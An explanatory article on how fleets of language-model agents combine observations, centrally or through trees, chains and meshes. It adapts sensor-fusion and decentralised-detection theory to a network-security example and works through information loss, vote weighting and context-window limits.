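# Centralised and decentralised fusion in fleets of AI agents

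## What is combined, and where the combining can sit

Fusion combines what several sources observe or conclude into one estimate or decision. Engineers worked out its theory for radar and other sensors. A radar measures an aircraft's distance well and its direction poorly, an infrared camera does the reverse, and the two together fix the aircraft's position better than either could alone. The same problem now arises in fleets of AI agents when each agent sees only part of a situation. These agents are programs, built on language models, that read files, run software tools and take actions towards a goal. In centralised fusion, every agent sends its material to one controller, which combines it. In decentralised fusion, the agents form their own views and reconcile them without a central controller.

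A company might use four agents to guard its computer network, one each for the login records, the mail server, the staff laptops and outgoing internet traffic. One night the mail agent finds a message with a suspicious link, the login agent finds an accountant's password in use from a foreign address, and the traffic agent notices a slow upload to an unknown server. The laptop agent finds nothing odd. Each of these events could be innocent, because accountants travel and people back up their files, but together they look like a theft. The fleet must decide whether an attack is under way and whether to cut off machines, which would needlessly stop the accounts department from working if the alarm is false. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent teams, defines what each agent perceives as a local view of the whole plus the messages that other agents sent it in the last round.

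Security engineers have built systems of this form for decades. In an early prototype, *DIDS (Distributed Intrusion Detection System)*, monitors on individual machines and local networks reduced the data, and a central "director" analysed it. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists a version with language models that puts a small agent at each network node for local detection and aggregates the results centrally. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case at a major UK telecoms provider, where a coordinator agent directs two specialists, one that searches threat reports and one that queries a database of known vulnerabilities.

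### Three separate choices

Calling a fleet "centralised" or "decentralised" tends to conflate three choices its designer has to make: what the agents send, where the combining happens, and who may act on the result or override it.

The login agent can send three kinds of message. It can forward its raw observations, the login records themselves. It can send a summary, which is any shorter message computed from the records, such as "one account, new country, 02:14" or a probability of attack. Or it can send only a vote of attack or no attack. Combining votes without the evidence behind them is called decision fusion. *AgenticCyber* (2025), a design for threat detection, uses summaries. Its agents for logs, video and audio each return a threat probability between 0 and 1 and an explanation in words, so that the raw streams do not overwhelm the language model at the centre.

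The combining can happen at one node (the fusion centre), in layers where each node combines a few inputs and passes the result up, or separately at every agent. The choice of arrangement does not determine what the messages contain. *Taxonomy and Survey of Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Vasilomanolakis, Karuppayah and colleagues, 2015) describes systems whose monitors all report to one central analysis unit and can send either alerts from local detection or data extracted from the traffic.

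The authority to act can sit somewhere other than where information is combined. The fusion centre may put the chance of an attack at 90% but be unable to disconnect anything, because the company reserves that power for the engineer on duty. Or each agent may have permission to isolate machines in its own part of the network, whatever the centre concludes. In many fleets the centre is an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, list how an orchestrator combines its agents' outputs and whether it can override their decisions as separate settings. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, make a related distinction. They define knowledge as partitioned when no participant holds all of it and nobody announces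 who holds a given fact, and authority as partitioned when an agent cannot perform a consequential action itself and must obtain it from whichever participant can.

A designer can set the three independently. Suppose each of the four guards copies its raw logs to the other three, and each then works out the probability of an attack from the full set. The messages carry as much information as in the most centralised design, but no central agent combines them. The company can still give the power to cut off a server to one agent, to all four or to none.

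Warships began to use such an arrangement in the mid-1990s. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a network in which ships exchange unfiltered radar measurements of range, bearing and elevation. A processor on each ship independently combines them into tracks, weighting each measurement by the accuracy of its sensor. According to the US Navy, all units run identical algorithms on the shared data and so display the same air tracks. One designated control unit, however, can set the rules by which every ship classifies a target, and can switch on automated engagement recommendations. Individual ships launch the missiles, and may fire at a target that only another ship's radar has found.

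In theory, too, where the combining happens need not change the answer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a group of monitors that watch a financial system. It finds that they can base their decisions on the same shared estimate whether they send their observations to a fusion centre or broadcast them over a connected network. This equivalence depends on sharing the observations. If the monitors keep them private and communicate only with their neighbours, there is in general no common summary of fixed size that contains everything needed for the decision.

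### The engineers' list of trade-offs

The theory developed in target tracking, which uses readings from several sensors to estimate where moving objects are. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored much of the early work through its Distributed Sensor Networks programme, and Lincoln Laboratory built a test bed that tracked aircraft by sound. In 1997, Liggins, Chong and colleagues reviewed the field in *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking* and gave a comparison that lecturers still teach.

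They regard a single centre as theoretically optimal on two conditions: the links can carry all the sensor data to it, and it has the computing power to process them. Against this they set several advantages of distributing the work:

- Each node has a lighter processing load, and nobody has to maintain one large central database.
- The links carry less traffic, especially when nodes report less often than their sensors take readings.
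- Users get results sooner, because the results have less far to travel.
- The system survives damage better, because it has no single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts the whole.

Another reason, which has little to do with merit, is that engineers often have to build a fusion system out of older ones. Orguner notes in the lecture slides *Target Tracking* that some radars do not supply raw data at all. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, repeats the older view that the limitations of centralised fusion are "operational rather than mathematical".

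Engineers made these claims about sensors, and whether they hold for AI agents needs testing. The list also credits "distribution" with some benefits that come from the content of the messages. Traffic, for example, falls mainly because nodes send results instead of data. The warships' network has no central combiner, and when a link breaks the other units route data around it, so it keeps the survival advantage. But it does not save on traffic or processing, because every ship receives every measurement and needs a processor with capacity comparable to the combat systems of an entire battle force. In 1995 that meant thirty microprocessors in a reinforced cabinet. A hub that collects only votes, by contrast, needs hardly any traffic but is still a single point of failure. Liggins and colleagues treat "which sensors report to which node" and "raw data or results" as separate design questions,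 but their summary list does not separate them. They also warn that one report can reach a node by two routes and be counted twice, a hazard that a single centre fed with raw data avoids.

### From sensors to language models

A language-model agent's raw observations are the log lines, files and tool outputs it has read, or at the fullest the transcript of its whole session. Kim and colleagues write this as a history. After each step, the system appends the agent's action and the resulting observation. It truncates the history when the text exceeds the context window, which is the amount a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words).

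The items on the 1997 list carry over fairly directly. Accuracy is how often the guards reach the right verdict. Communication load is the number of tokens they send one another, and processing load is the number each has to read, which cannot exceed its context window. Delay is mostly the time taken by model calls that must run one after another before anyone can act. Survival is whether the other agents can still reach a verdict if the orchestrator crashes. Survival matters in practice because centralised systems are among the most widely used designs, according to *InconLens* (2026). In these systems, an orchestrator splits up the request, assigns the subtasks, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

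Agents often cannot send everything to the orchestrator. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) observes that the constraints that lead people to use several agents also tend to prevent full sharing. These constraints are limited bandwidth, memory and context length, and observations in a form that another agent cannot read. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a tax, because the agents have to compress the overall context into messages and lose some of it.

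The comparison with radar is less exact in other respects. A radar sends a number with a known error, which the fusion rule can use to weight it. The login agent instead sends a sentence, such as "Unusual access to the finance account", that has no error bar and that two readers may interpret differently. Older coordination schemes such as blackboard systems, in which programs post to a common store, were designed for structured formats, and Kim and colleagues think this limits their direct use for language-model agents. Attaching a probability to the sentence, as in *AgenticCyber*, provides a number again, but it helps only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the events an agent rates at 70% turn out to be real.

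The classical claim about survival concerns nodes that drop out, but a language-model agent can also fail while still running. It can report, in fluent prose, a login that never happened, or wrongly explain a real one as innocent. Sensors produce plausible errors too. The naval engineers found that a rate of false tracks that was tolerable for one ship was often too high for a network of ships, and they added processing to deal with it. But they knew a lot about the sources of false tracks, such as radar clutter, and how language models misread logs is less well understood.

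The basic fusion formula of Liggins and colleagues also assumes that the errors of different measurements are independent, given the true state of the world. This is plausible for a radar and an infrared camera, which rely on different physics, but much less so for four agents that run the same language model. If one agent mistakes a disguised upload for a backup, the others may well do the same, and four matching reports would then provide little more evidence than one.

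Agents also differ from radars in how they gather observations, and this limits what even the richest message can contain. A rotating radar sweeps the sky whatever its operator expects to find, but an agent mostly observes what it asks for. In the formalism of Kim and colleagues, each observation is the environment's response to an action the agent selected. If the traffic agent never queries the finance server, even its complete transcript will not reveal the upload.

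### Stars, chains, trees and meshes

The network shape, or topology, is the pattern of who can send to whom. In a star, all four guards exchange messages with one hub. In a chain, the mail agent passes its findings to the login agent, which adds its own and passes them on. In a tree, messages travel up through layers. For example, two agents might report to a supervisor for staff accounts and two to a supervisor for machines, with both supervisors reporting to one agent above them. In a mesh, any two agents can exchange messages. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, adds rings and layered networks to the list. Among well-known agent systems, *ST-EVO* (2026) classes MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains and AutoGen as a star.

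*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) built all four shapes from the same population of agents. In its mesh, every agent answers a question alone, then receives all the others' answers and may revise its own. In its chain, the agents work one after another in a shuffled order. In its star, every agent except the hub answers independently and in parallel. Its tree of fifteen agents has eight at the bottom, then four, two and one. A full mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so fifteen agents have 105 links in a mesh and 14 in any of the other shapes. All the runs ended with the same plurality vote, and the shape determined whose answers each agent could read before it.

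A diagram of the links between agents can give a wrong picture of what each agent knows. If the hub of a star keeps its log in a file that all the agents can read, each of them can know as much as it would in a mesh. When Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared shapes in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, they let agents see only their direct neighbours' messages, because a shared state that everyone could read would have made every shape equally dense.

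Researchers use "decentralised" for different structures. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues usually mean a tree, with a central analysis unit at the top, while Kim and colleagues mean a mesh, in which all agents exchange information with each other and there is no orchestrator. A finding about "decentralised" fleets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers built.

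### Theorems, experiments and field records

The central theorem for fusion is that an ideal combiner never does worse with all the raw observations than with summaries of them, whatever the sensors or models. A language model reading forty thousand log lines is not an ideal combiner. For real fleets, the theorem therefore gives an upper limit on performance but doesn't predict how far below it each design will fall.

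Controlled experiments measure that gap for particular models and tasks. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, varying only the coordination structure and the model, so that they could trace differences in performance to the structure. Such control is hard to achieve. Hsu and Lu gave agents eighteen customer-service tasks under several arrangements. In one, a single known intermediary held all the tools, while in another, six participants each held a share of the tools and did not announce which ones. All four models succeeded less often with six participants, though the drop was statistically clear for only two models. Hsu and Lu acknowledge that the six-participant arrangement also meant more recipients, narrower roles, refusals of any request outside a participant's remit, and no referrals to the right colleague. Their result reflects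 all these changes together, so it cannot identify partitioned knowledge or partitioned authority as the cause.

Field records come from fleets in real use, with real attackers, broken links and busy staff. They are the best source on failures that no experimenter thought to stage. Their weakness is that they lack a comparison, because a company seldom runs a second fleet, connected differently, against the same attacks at the same time. The study of the UK telecoms provider took the feedback it received as a sign that agent teams are a viable way to scale up security operations, and such a record can establish little more than that.

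## Theorems on what is lost when agents send summaries or votes

The theorem that an ideal combiner never does worse with the raw observations has a short proof. Let *Y* be the truth (attack or no attack), *X* everything the four guards observed, and *M* the messages they send. The guards compute *M* from *X*, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to *Y*. A combiner that has *X* can simulate those messages, tossing a coin wherever the guards would have tossed one, and then apply the best decision rule for *M*. It therefore does at least as well as any combiner that has only *M*, and may do better by using details that the messages left out. The information theory version is the data processing inequality, I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*), where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

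It makes no difference whether the guards report once or argue for ten rounds, because either way they compute the final transcript from what they saw. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to teams of language models and shows that voting and debate among ideal reasoners both produce a "garbling" of the agents' pooled private information, the statistician David Blackwell's term for a blurred or thinned-out version of a signal. A garbled signal never serves a decision-maker better than the original, whatever their goals.

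In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove that what they call a delegated decision network, however it is wired, has an expected loss at least as high as that of one ideal decision-maker who sees all the same evidence. Each node in the network is an agent, such as a planner, a worker or a reviewer. Some evidence, such as the user's request, reaches every node, and some, such as a tool's output, reaches only one. Messages flow forward without loops until the last node acts.

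### What the proof assumes

The imitation argument assumes a reader that can take in all of *X* and compute anything from it with unlimited computation. Language models fall short of that, and the ranking can reverse in theoretical models where the reader has limits. Under this assumption, the theorem also assigns zero value to working out what the data already determine, which is much of what people want from specialist agents. If the laptop agent spends an hour establishing that a file is malicious, it has added no information in this sense, because the file already determined the answer and an ideal reader would have seen it at once.

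The proof also assumes that delay does no harm, but complete logs are of little use if they arrive after the upload has finished. The reader must also be honest and competent, because a hijacked centre with all the evidence can do more harm than an honest one with four votes.

The proof assumes that both designs use the same observations. If news of the foreign login prompts the traffic agent to query the finance server, the fleet gains new evidence, and the inequality no longer ranks the two designs. Ao and colleagues similarly distinguish a critic that only re-reads the final transcript, which cannot improve the best achievable decision, from a test that runs the code, which can because its result is a new observation.

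They conclude that an experimenter comparing architectures must match the retrieved evidence and the amount of text that reaches the final decision, as well as the tools and prompts that Kim and colleagues held fixed. Otherwise one architecture may score better just because it had more information.

### The size of the loss

The inequality gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Measuring the size requires a way of scoring forecasts, and the most convenient is logarithmic scoring, which gives a forecaster who assigned probability *q* to what happened a penalty of −log *q*. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty for a forecast of 50% is 1 bit whatever happens. For a forecast of 90%, it is 0.15 bits when the forecast is right and 3.3 bits when it is wrong.

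The best forecaster who has read only *M* pays H(*Y* | *M*) on average, which is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains after reading the messages. The best forecaster who has read *X* pays H(*Y* | *X*). Since *M* adds nothing for someone who already has *X*, the difference comes to

H(*Y* | *M*) − H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *X* | *M*).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knew the messages would still learn about the truth from the raw observations. It is zero only if an ideal reader would reach the same probabilities from the messages as from the observations.

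Ao and colleagues derive this as one case of a more general result. Under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the loss from communication equals the average distance between the probabilities the full evidence supports and those the messages support. The scoring rule determines how that distance is measured; for the Brier score, another common rule, it is the squared difference. Under logarithmic scoring, the losses along a chain of agents add up, with one non-negative term for each handover, so no later agent can recover what an earlier one dropped.

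The number of agents or rounds is therefore a poor way to judge a fleet, because a long chain loses nothing if every handover preserves the probabilities, and one bad summary can lose everything. Ao and colleagues show that when all the agents work from the same evidence, as planners, critics and reviewers with a common prompt often do, designing the organisation reduces to choosing how to compress that evidence into the message the last agent reads. This reduction fails when agents hold different private evidence, as the four guards do. The general ceiling still holds for them, but finding the best messages is much harder.

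The formula also assumes that whoever reads the messages uses them perfectly. In the experiments of Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of four-option questions correctly by itself and 22.5% after a relay of five agents. An ideal reader would score about 25% by guessing even if the messages were empty, so lost information cannot fully explain the drop.

### Probabilities that lose nothing and probabilities that lose everything

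As a compromise, each agent can send its probability of an attack. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, define the reporting loss of this scheme as the formula above with exact probabilities in place of *M*, given any evidence that all the agents share. The loss can be zero or total, and because the reports are exact by assumption, any loss comes from the format and not from mistakes by the agents.

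It is zero when the agents' private observations are independent given the truth. That means that once you know whether an attack is under way, the login records tell you nothing further about what the mail agent saw. Bayes' rule then lets the centre multiply the evidence together, provided that it corrects for what the agents have in common. In terms of odds (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack), the rule for *n* agents is

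joint odds = product of the agents' odds ÷ (shared odds)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The division is needed because each agent's report already includes the shared evidence, so the product contains it *n* times instead of once.

The correction can change the answer greatly. Suppose three guards all know that 20% of nights like this one involve an attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then checks its own independent records and reports an attack probability of 50%, so each guard's evidence has multiplied the odds by four. Combining all three guards' evidence multiplies the odds by 64, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the shared starting point had been 80%, the same three reports would have given a joint probability of 6%. Averaging the reports gives 50% in both cases.

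A centre that receives exact probabilities thus also needs to know what the agents believed before they looked at their private records. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that all answers were equally likely at the start, which lets them multiply the agents' probabilities directly. They note that the product is exact only if the agents' information is independent given the truth, and that it becomes overconfident as the overlap in their information grows.

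Chu and Shen illustrate total loss with an order for a connector. One agent knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The ordered and delivered types are independent, and each is equally likely to be either one. The centre has to determine whether they match. Each agent sees only one of the two types, so its honest probability of a match is always 50%. The centre therefore learns nothing from the two reports, although the agents' two facts together would settle the question. The reporting loss is log 2, or one bit, which is all the initial uncertainty about the match.

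The scheme fails even though both agents are perfectly calibrated, because their observations are completely dependent given the truth. Once you know that the connectors match, you can infer either type from the other. Naming the connector type takes one bit and would resolve the case, while a probability to ten decimal places would not. The guards could fail in the same way. Suppose the login agent knows which country the accountant's account is being used from, and the mail agent knows from a hotel booking where the accountant is. Each fact alone may barely change the probability of an attack, even though a mismatch between them would be close to proof.

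More conversation doesn't help if the agents exchange only their beliefs. Robert Aumann's theorem holds that two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each one's probability is common knowledge. The connector agents agree on 50% in the first round and stay there. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) notes that recent proofs that such exchanges lead to good decisions have needed extra assumptions, for example about the shared prior. Reporting loss also occurs in practice, as Chu and Shen measured penalties in a language model close to the predicted ones.

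### What a vote leaves out

A vote carries less information than a probability, and the centre can make things worse by counting votes badly. For example, suppose three agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent errors and a 50% chance of an attack. The majority is right if all three agents are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), if the strong agent and exactly one weak agent are right (0.432), or if only the two weak agents are right (0.036). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong agent alone.

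The remedy is to weight each vote by the log-odds of its being right, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and to follow the side with the larger total. Engineers call this the Chair–Varshney rule. With natural logarithms, the strong agent's vote weighs 2.20 and each weak agent's 0.41. It would take six weak agents, all agreeing, to outvote the strong one, so with only two the weighted vote always follows the strong agent and is right 90% of the time. *Detection performance vs. complexity in parallel decentralized Bayesian decision fusion* (Dong and Kam, 2017) reviews the general result behind this rule. If observations are independent given the truth, the best fusion rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the votes are under each hypothesis. If an agent's false-alarm and miss rates differ, its "yes" and its "no" get different weights.

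In this example, the weak agents never change the verdict, but their votes do affect how much it should be trusted. The verdict is 95% likely to be right if both agree with the strong agent, 90% if they split, and 80% if both dissent. This matters when a human can step in. Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy is to compare, case by case, the expected loss of acting automatically with the cost of a review. Suppose a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 15%. A centre that sees all three votes should call the engineer only when both weak agents dissent, which happens on 18% of nights. A centre that sees only the majority's verdict always faces a 21% chance of error, so it has to call the engineer every night.

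Weighting votes well cannot recover the information each agent discarded when it reduced its evidence to a yes or a no. For example, nine agents might each have one noisy reading, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.524 if there is an attack and −0.524 if there is none. An agent that votes according to the sign of its reading is right 70% of the time. If the centre averages the nine readings themselves, the noise shrinks by a factor of three (the square root of nine), and the centre is right about 94% of the time. If it receives only the votes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Votes do worse because a reading of +3 and a reading of +0.01 produce the same vote, although the first is strong evidence and the second is nearly worthless.

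A fleet can make up for the loss by adding agents. Thirteen voters reach 93.8% and fifteen reach 95.0%, so it takes 13 to 15 votes to match nine readings. For larger fleets, the chance of error falls roughly like *e*<sup>−0.138*n*</sup> with *n* readings and like *e*<sup>−0.087*n*</sup> with *n* votes, so voting needs about 1.6 times as many agents. If the agents could send exact probabilities, nothing would be lost, because in this example the log-odds are the reading multiplied by a constant.

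### Decentralised detection

The numbers 0.138 and 0.087 are error exponents, the rates at which the chance of error shrinks as a network grows. Error exponents became the main tool of a field that began with a 1981 paper by Tenney and Sandell. In that paper, several sensors each make an observation and send a summary of it to a fusion centre, using rules agreed in advance. The task is to find the rules that make the centre's decision as good as possible.

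When observations are independent, the best rule is for each sensor to work out how much more probable its reading is under one hypothesis than under the other, and report which side of a threshold that ratio falls on. Choosing the thresholds is hard because the best threshold for one sensor depends on those of all the others. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, note that this requires solving a system of nonlinear equations, one for each threshold, which is difficult even for moderately sized networks. If the observations are dependent, the design problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Theorists therefore mostly assume independence and study what happens as the number of sensors goes to infinity.

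Tay and colleagues asked whether the network's shape affects the error exponent. A tree uses less energy than a star, but its relays, the nodes that merge messages on the way up, discard information. The researchers' criterion, which would suit many security teams, was to make missed attacks as rare as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a fixed limit.

They found, to their surprise, that the tree achieves the same exponent as the star if the number of layers stays bounded and nearly all the nodes are leaves (sensors at the bottom of the tree), even when every relay sends only one bit. In their simplest example, two relays each collect messages from half of the sensors, and the centre declares "no attack" only if both relays do. The centre therefore misses an attack only if both relays miss it. Each relay's probability of a miss shrinks at the star's rate for half as many sensors,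 so the product of the two probabilities shrinks at the full rate. The relays' false alarm probabilities roughly add up, but the total only has to stay under a fixed limit, so each relay can be allowed half of that limit.

The result breaks down if any of its conditions fails:

- **Both kinds of error must shrink.** If the aim is to minimise the overall chance of error, the two-relay tree is strictly worse than the star. A false alarm from either relay now does real damage, and each relay has only half of the sensors to guard against it.
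- **Many relays are small.** If a lasting share of the sensors report to relays that serve only a few each, one-bit relays lose too much. A tree in which every relay serves two sensors has a strictly worse exponent.
- **The tree keeps getting taller.** The proof no longer goes through, and at least one family of such trees is known to have errors that shrink more slowly than exponentially.

In the favourable case, the star also receives compressed messages, so a tree that matches it does as well as a network of voters, but not necessarily as well as a centre with the raw readings. The theorem itself concerns the limit of very many sensors. Tay and colleagues warn that a relay network may need to be considerably larger than a star before the exponent is a good guide to its actual error, and a fleet of four or even forty agents may be much too small for that.

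### Tall trees and long chains

The opposite extreme is a tree in which every relay merges just two one-bit messages into one. Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011) showed in *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* that, after an initial phase, the total error is roughly squared every two layers. Adding two layers requires four times as many sensors, which in a star would raise the error to the fourth power. The tree's error exponent therefore grows only with the square root of the number of sensors.

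Each agent in a chain adds a layer. Suppose each agent reaches its own verdict, which is right 70% of the time, then hears its predecessor's one-bit conclusion and passes on its best guess. The second agent has two verdicts to go on, its own and its predecessor's, and each is 70% reliable. If they conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that the agent sides with its predecessor. It then always repeats its predecessor's conclusion, so it is still right 70% of the time. The third agent faces the same choice, and a chain of any length never gets past 70%. Better rules improve on this, but even when a chain's error goes to zero, it does so more slowly than exponentially.

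The table gives the chance of error for agents that are each right 70% of the time. Their readings are normally distributed, as before, and the chance of an attack is 50%. The tree follows the recursion of Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, and the chain follows the simple rule just described.

| Agents | Readings pooled at one centre | Votes sent to one centre | One-bit tree of pairs | One-bit chain |
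|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.7% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 30% |
| 64 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 3.5% | 30% |

The differences between the last three columns come from merging one-bit messages, not from the shape alone. If each agent in the chain instead added its own log-odds to a running total and passed it on, the last agent would know exactly what a centre with all the readings knows. For independent evidence, sending one accurate number per link makes every shape in the table, including the tree, as good as the first column.

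### Letting agents hear each other

In the networks above, messages travel only towards the centre. Letting agents hear one another's reports before they commit themselves does not always improve detection. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (Tay, 2011) analyses sensors that send one message, learn the first messages of some or all of the others, and then send a second. The error exponent is no better than if every sensor had sent both messages without hearing from the others. This result requires a centre that remembers everything it received. In another design, the centre reduces the first group's messages to a one-bit preliminary verdict, keeps only that bit, and broadcasts it to a second group. Hearing the verdict can help the second group, but the network still does worse than a plain star.

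This result applies to interchangeable sensors that all measure the same thing, but not to agents with different jobs. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent holds a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry the decision depends on. If the table's holder has to speak first, it must send on the order of 64 bits to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, it needs six bits to name the entry, and the holder needs one bit to answer. Listening helps a lot when it tells an agent which part of its evidence matters, but very little when every agent's evidence matters in the same way.

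In *Large Deviations Performance of Consensus+Innovations Distributed Detection with Non-Gaussian Observations*, Bajović, Jakovetić and colleagues (2011) analysed a sensor network that has no centre and whose links fail at random. Each sensor updates a running average of the evidence with every new reading, then averages the result with those of the neighbours it can currently reach. The sensors exchange these averages, rather than votes, at every step. Above a certain level of connectivity, every sensor's error falls as fast over time as that of an ideal centre that collects all the readings. Below that level, it falls more slowly. The threshold depends on the kind of noise as well as on the links, so a network that is connected well enough for one type of sensor may not be for another.

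All these detection theorems concern a single yes-or-no question about which every sensor has some evidence. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, argue that topology barely matters in that setting if the agents are independent, because a majority vote drives the error to zero. This is right when every vote reaches the party that counts them, but the table shows how much topology can matter when relays merge votes on the way. Their larger point is that hard tasks seldom take this form. A proof or a program consists of many claims that depend on one another, and agents check small groups of claims for consistency. A passed check clears every claim in the group, but a failed check identifies the faulty claim only when the others are already known to be sound. The fleet's ability to resolve every claim therefore depends on which agents check which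 claims, and some assignments leave a cluster of claims that no further rounds of messages will settle. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove their results for agents that may fail to answer but never give a wrong answer with confidence, an assumption that suits proof checkers better than language models.

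## Models that limit bandwidth, delay and attention

The proof that a centre with all the raw observations never does worse assumes that the centre can read any amount of material. An orchestrator built on a language model is limited by its context window. A window of 200,000 tokens has room for 100 reports of 2,000 tokens, but only four transcripts of 50,000. The instructions and the model's own reasoning also take up space, so even the four guards' transcripts would not fit, and the designer would have to shorten them or add a layer.

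With a second layer, the fleet can have 10,000 agents if each supervisor reads 100 reports and writes one of the same length, and the centre reads 100 of those. But this compresses the evidence twice. Each agent reduces its 50,000-token transcript to 2,000 tokens, and each supervisor reduces 200,000 tokens of reports to 2,000. On average, 20 tokens per agent reach the centre, about enough for one short sentence.

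### When a tree amplifies a weak signal

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, built a theory on the limited number of tokens an agent can read. In a star, *N* agents each send *m* tokens to a hub with a window of *W* tokens, so *Nm* ≤ *W*. In a tree where each relay reads *b* messages, the limit is only *bm* ≤ *W*, and the number of agents can grow as *b*<sup>*L*</sup> with *L* layers. In this theory, a hierarchy is useful only for getting round the star's limit.

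Longer messages take up more of the window but lose less information. The theory assigns messages of *m* tokens a fidelity *γ*(*m*). It treats each message as a yes-or-no vote that the receiver misreads with probability *ε*, and sets *γ* = 1 − 2*ε*. The fidelity is 0.8 if the receiver misreads 10% of votes and zero if it misreads half. The theory similarly converts accuracy to a bias, which is twice the accuracy minus one. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2, and a coin toss has a bias of zero.

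Each link multiplies the bias by the fidelity, so the losses compound in a chain that adds no new evidence. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a bias of 0.8. After five links, each with a fidelity of 0.8, the conclusion received is right only 63% of the time.

In a tree, the links shrink the bias but the majority votes enlarge it. A majority of three independent voters who are each slightly better than chance has 1.5 times their bias, so one layer of a tree whose links have fidelity *γ* multiplies a weak bias by 1.5*γ*. If the fidelity is above 2/3, meaning that relays misread fewer than one vote in six, the bias grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If the fidelity is lower, the bias shrinks towards zero as the tree gets taller.

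For example, suppose that agents are right 60% of the time and report in groups of three. If relays misread 10% of votes, the formula gives an accuracy of 73% after five layers (243 agents) and 88% after ten (59,049 agents), with a ceiling of 94%. If they misread 20%, accuracy is 56% after five layers and 53% after ten, so the fleet does worse than a single agent. Even if agents are right 97% of the time, a tall tree with 10% misreading would lower the fleet's accuracy to 94%.

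Agents that tend to be wrong on the same cases make amplification harder, because a majority cannot correct an error that most voters share. Liu and colleagues checked this by simulating groups of five agents with a fidelity of 0.6. The signal collapsed once the correlation between the agents' errors passed about 0.24, as the formula predicts. But the simulation drew its votes from the same equations as the theory, so it confirms only the algebra and is not evidence about language models. They suggest ways to estimate fidelity and correlation in a real fleet, but did not measure either.

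The threshold matters most for tall, narrow trees. A majority vote of 99 independent voters multiplies a weak bias by about eight, so relays that each read 99 short reports could misread up to about 44% of them before the signal began to fade. Two layers of such relays can serve nearly 10,000 agents, and few fleets would need a third layer. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved in *Bayesian Detection in Bounded Height Tree Networks* that the overall chance of error still falls exponentially with the number of sensors when the height of the tree is bounded.

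A tree that amplifies the signal may still be a poor use of money. Doubling a weak bias in the tree of threes with 10% misreading takes about 64 times as many agents. No majority tree of one-bit votes can double it with fewer than four times as many agents. If a single agent can double its bias by thinking for four times as long, the tree has no advantage in this theory.

### What a crowded context costs

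A model may use evidence badly even when all of it fits in the context window. Many studies have found that language models become less accurate as their context fills up, although the effect varies between tasks and models. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this drawback against the drawbacks of passing work on through a summary.

Anchan and Sen model a task as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. The probability that a step fails depends on how much text is in the agent's context. A single agent keeps everything from the earlier steps, so its failure rate rises as it works. A fresh agent can take over instead, starting with only the task description and a summary. Its context is short, but the summary may have left out something it needs. The resulting loss of reliability is the handoff loss. The model measures the loss from both long contexts and handoffs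 as −log(1 − probability of failure), because losses on this scale can be added across steps. For small probabilities, the loss is roughly the probability itself.

One example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The assumed loss per step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token in the context, and the assumed handoff loss is 0.02. With these values, the single agent fails on about 1% of first steps, 5% of 22nd steps and 19% of 100th steps.

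A fresh agent that handles one transaction has 1,700 tokens in its context, which costs 0.0105, and the handoff brings the total to 0.0305. The single agent's cost per step passes that level at the twelfth transaction. But splitting the work does not pay yet at that point, because all the earlier handoffs cost more than they saved. If *λ* is the cost per token of context, *k* the tokens added per step, *s* the length of the summary and *h* the handoff loss, the totals are equal at a length of

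2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5.

One agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of single-transaction agents does better from 22 onwards.

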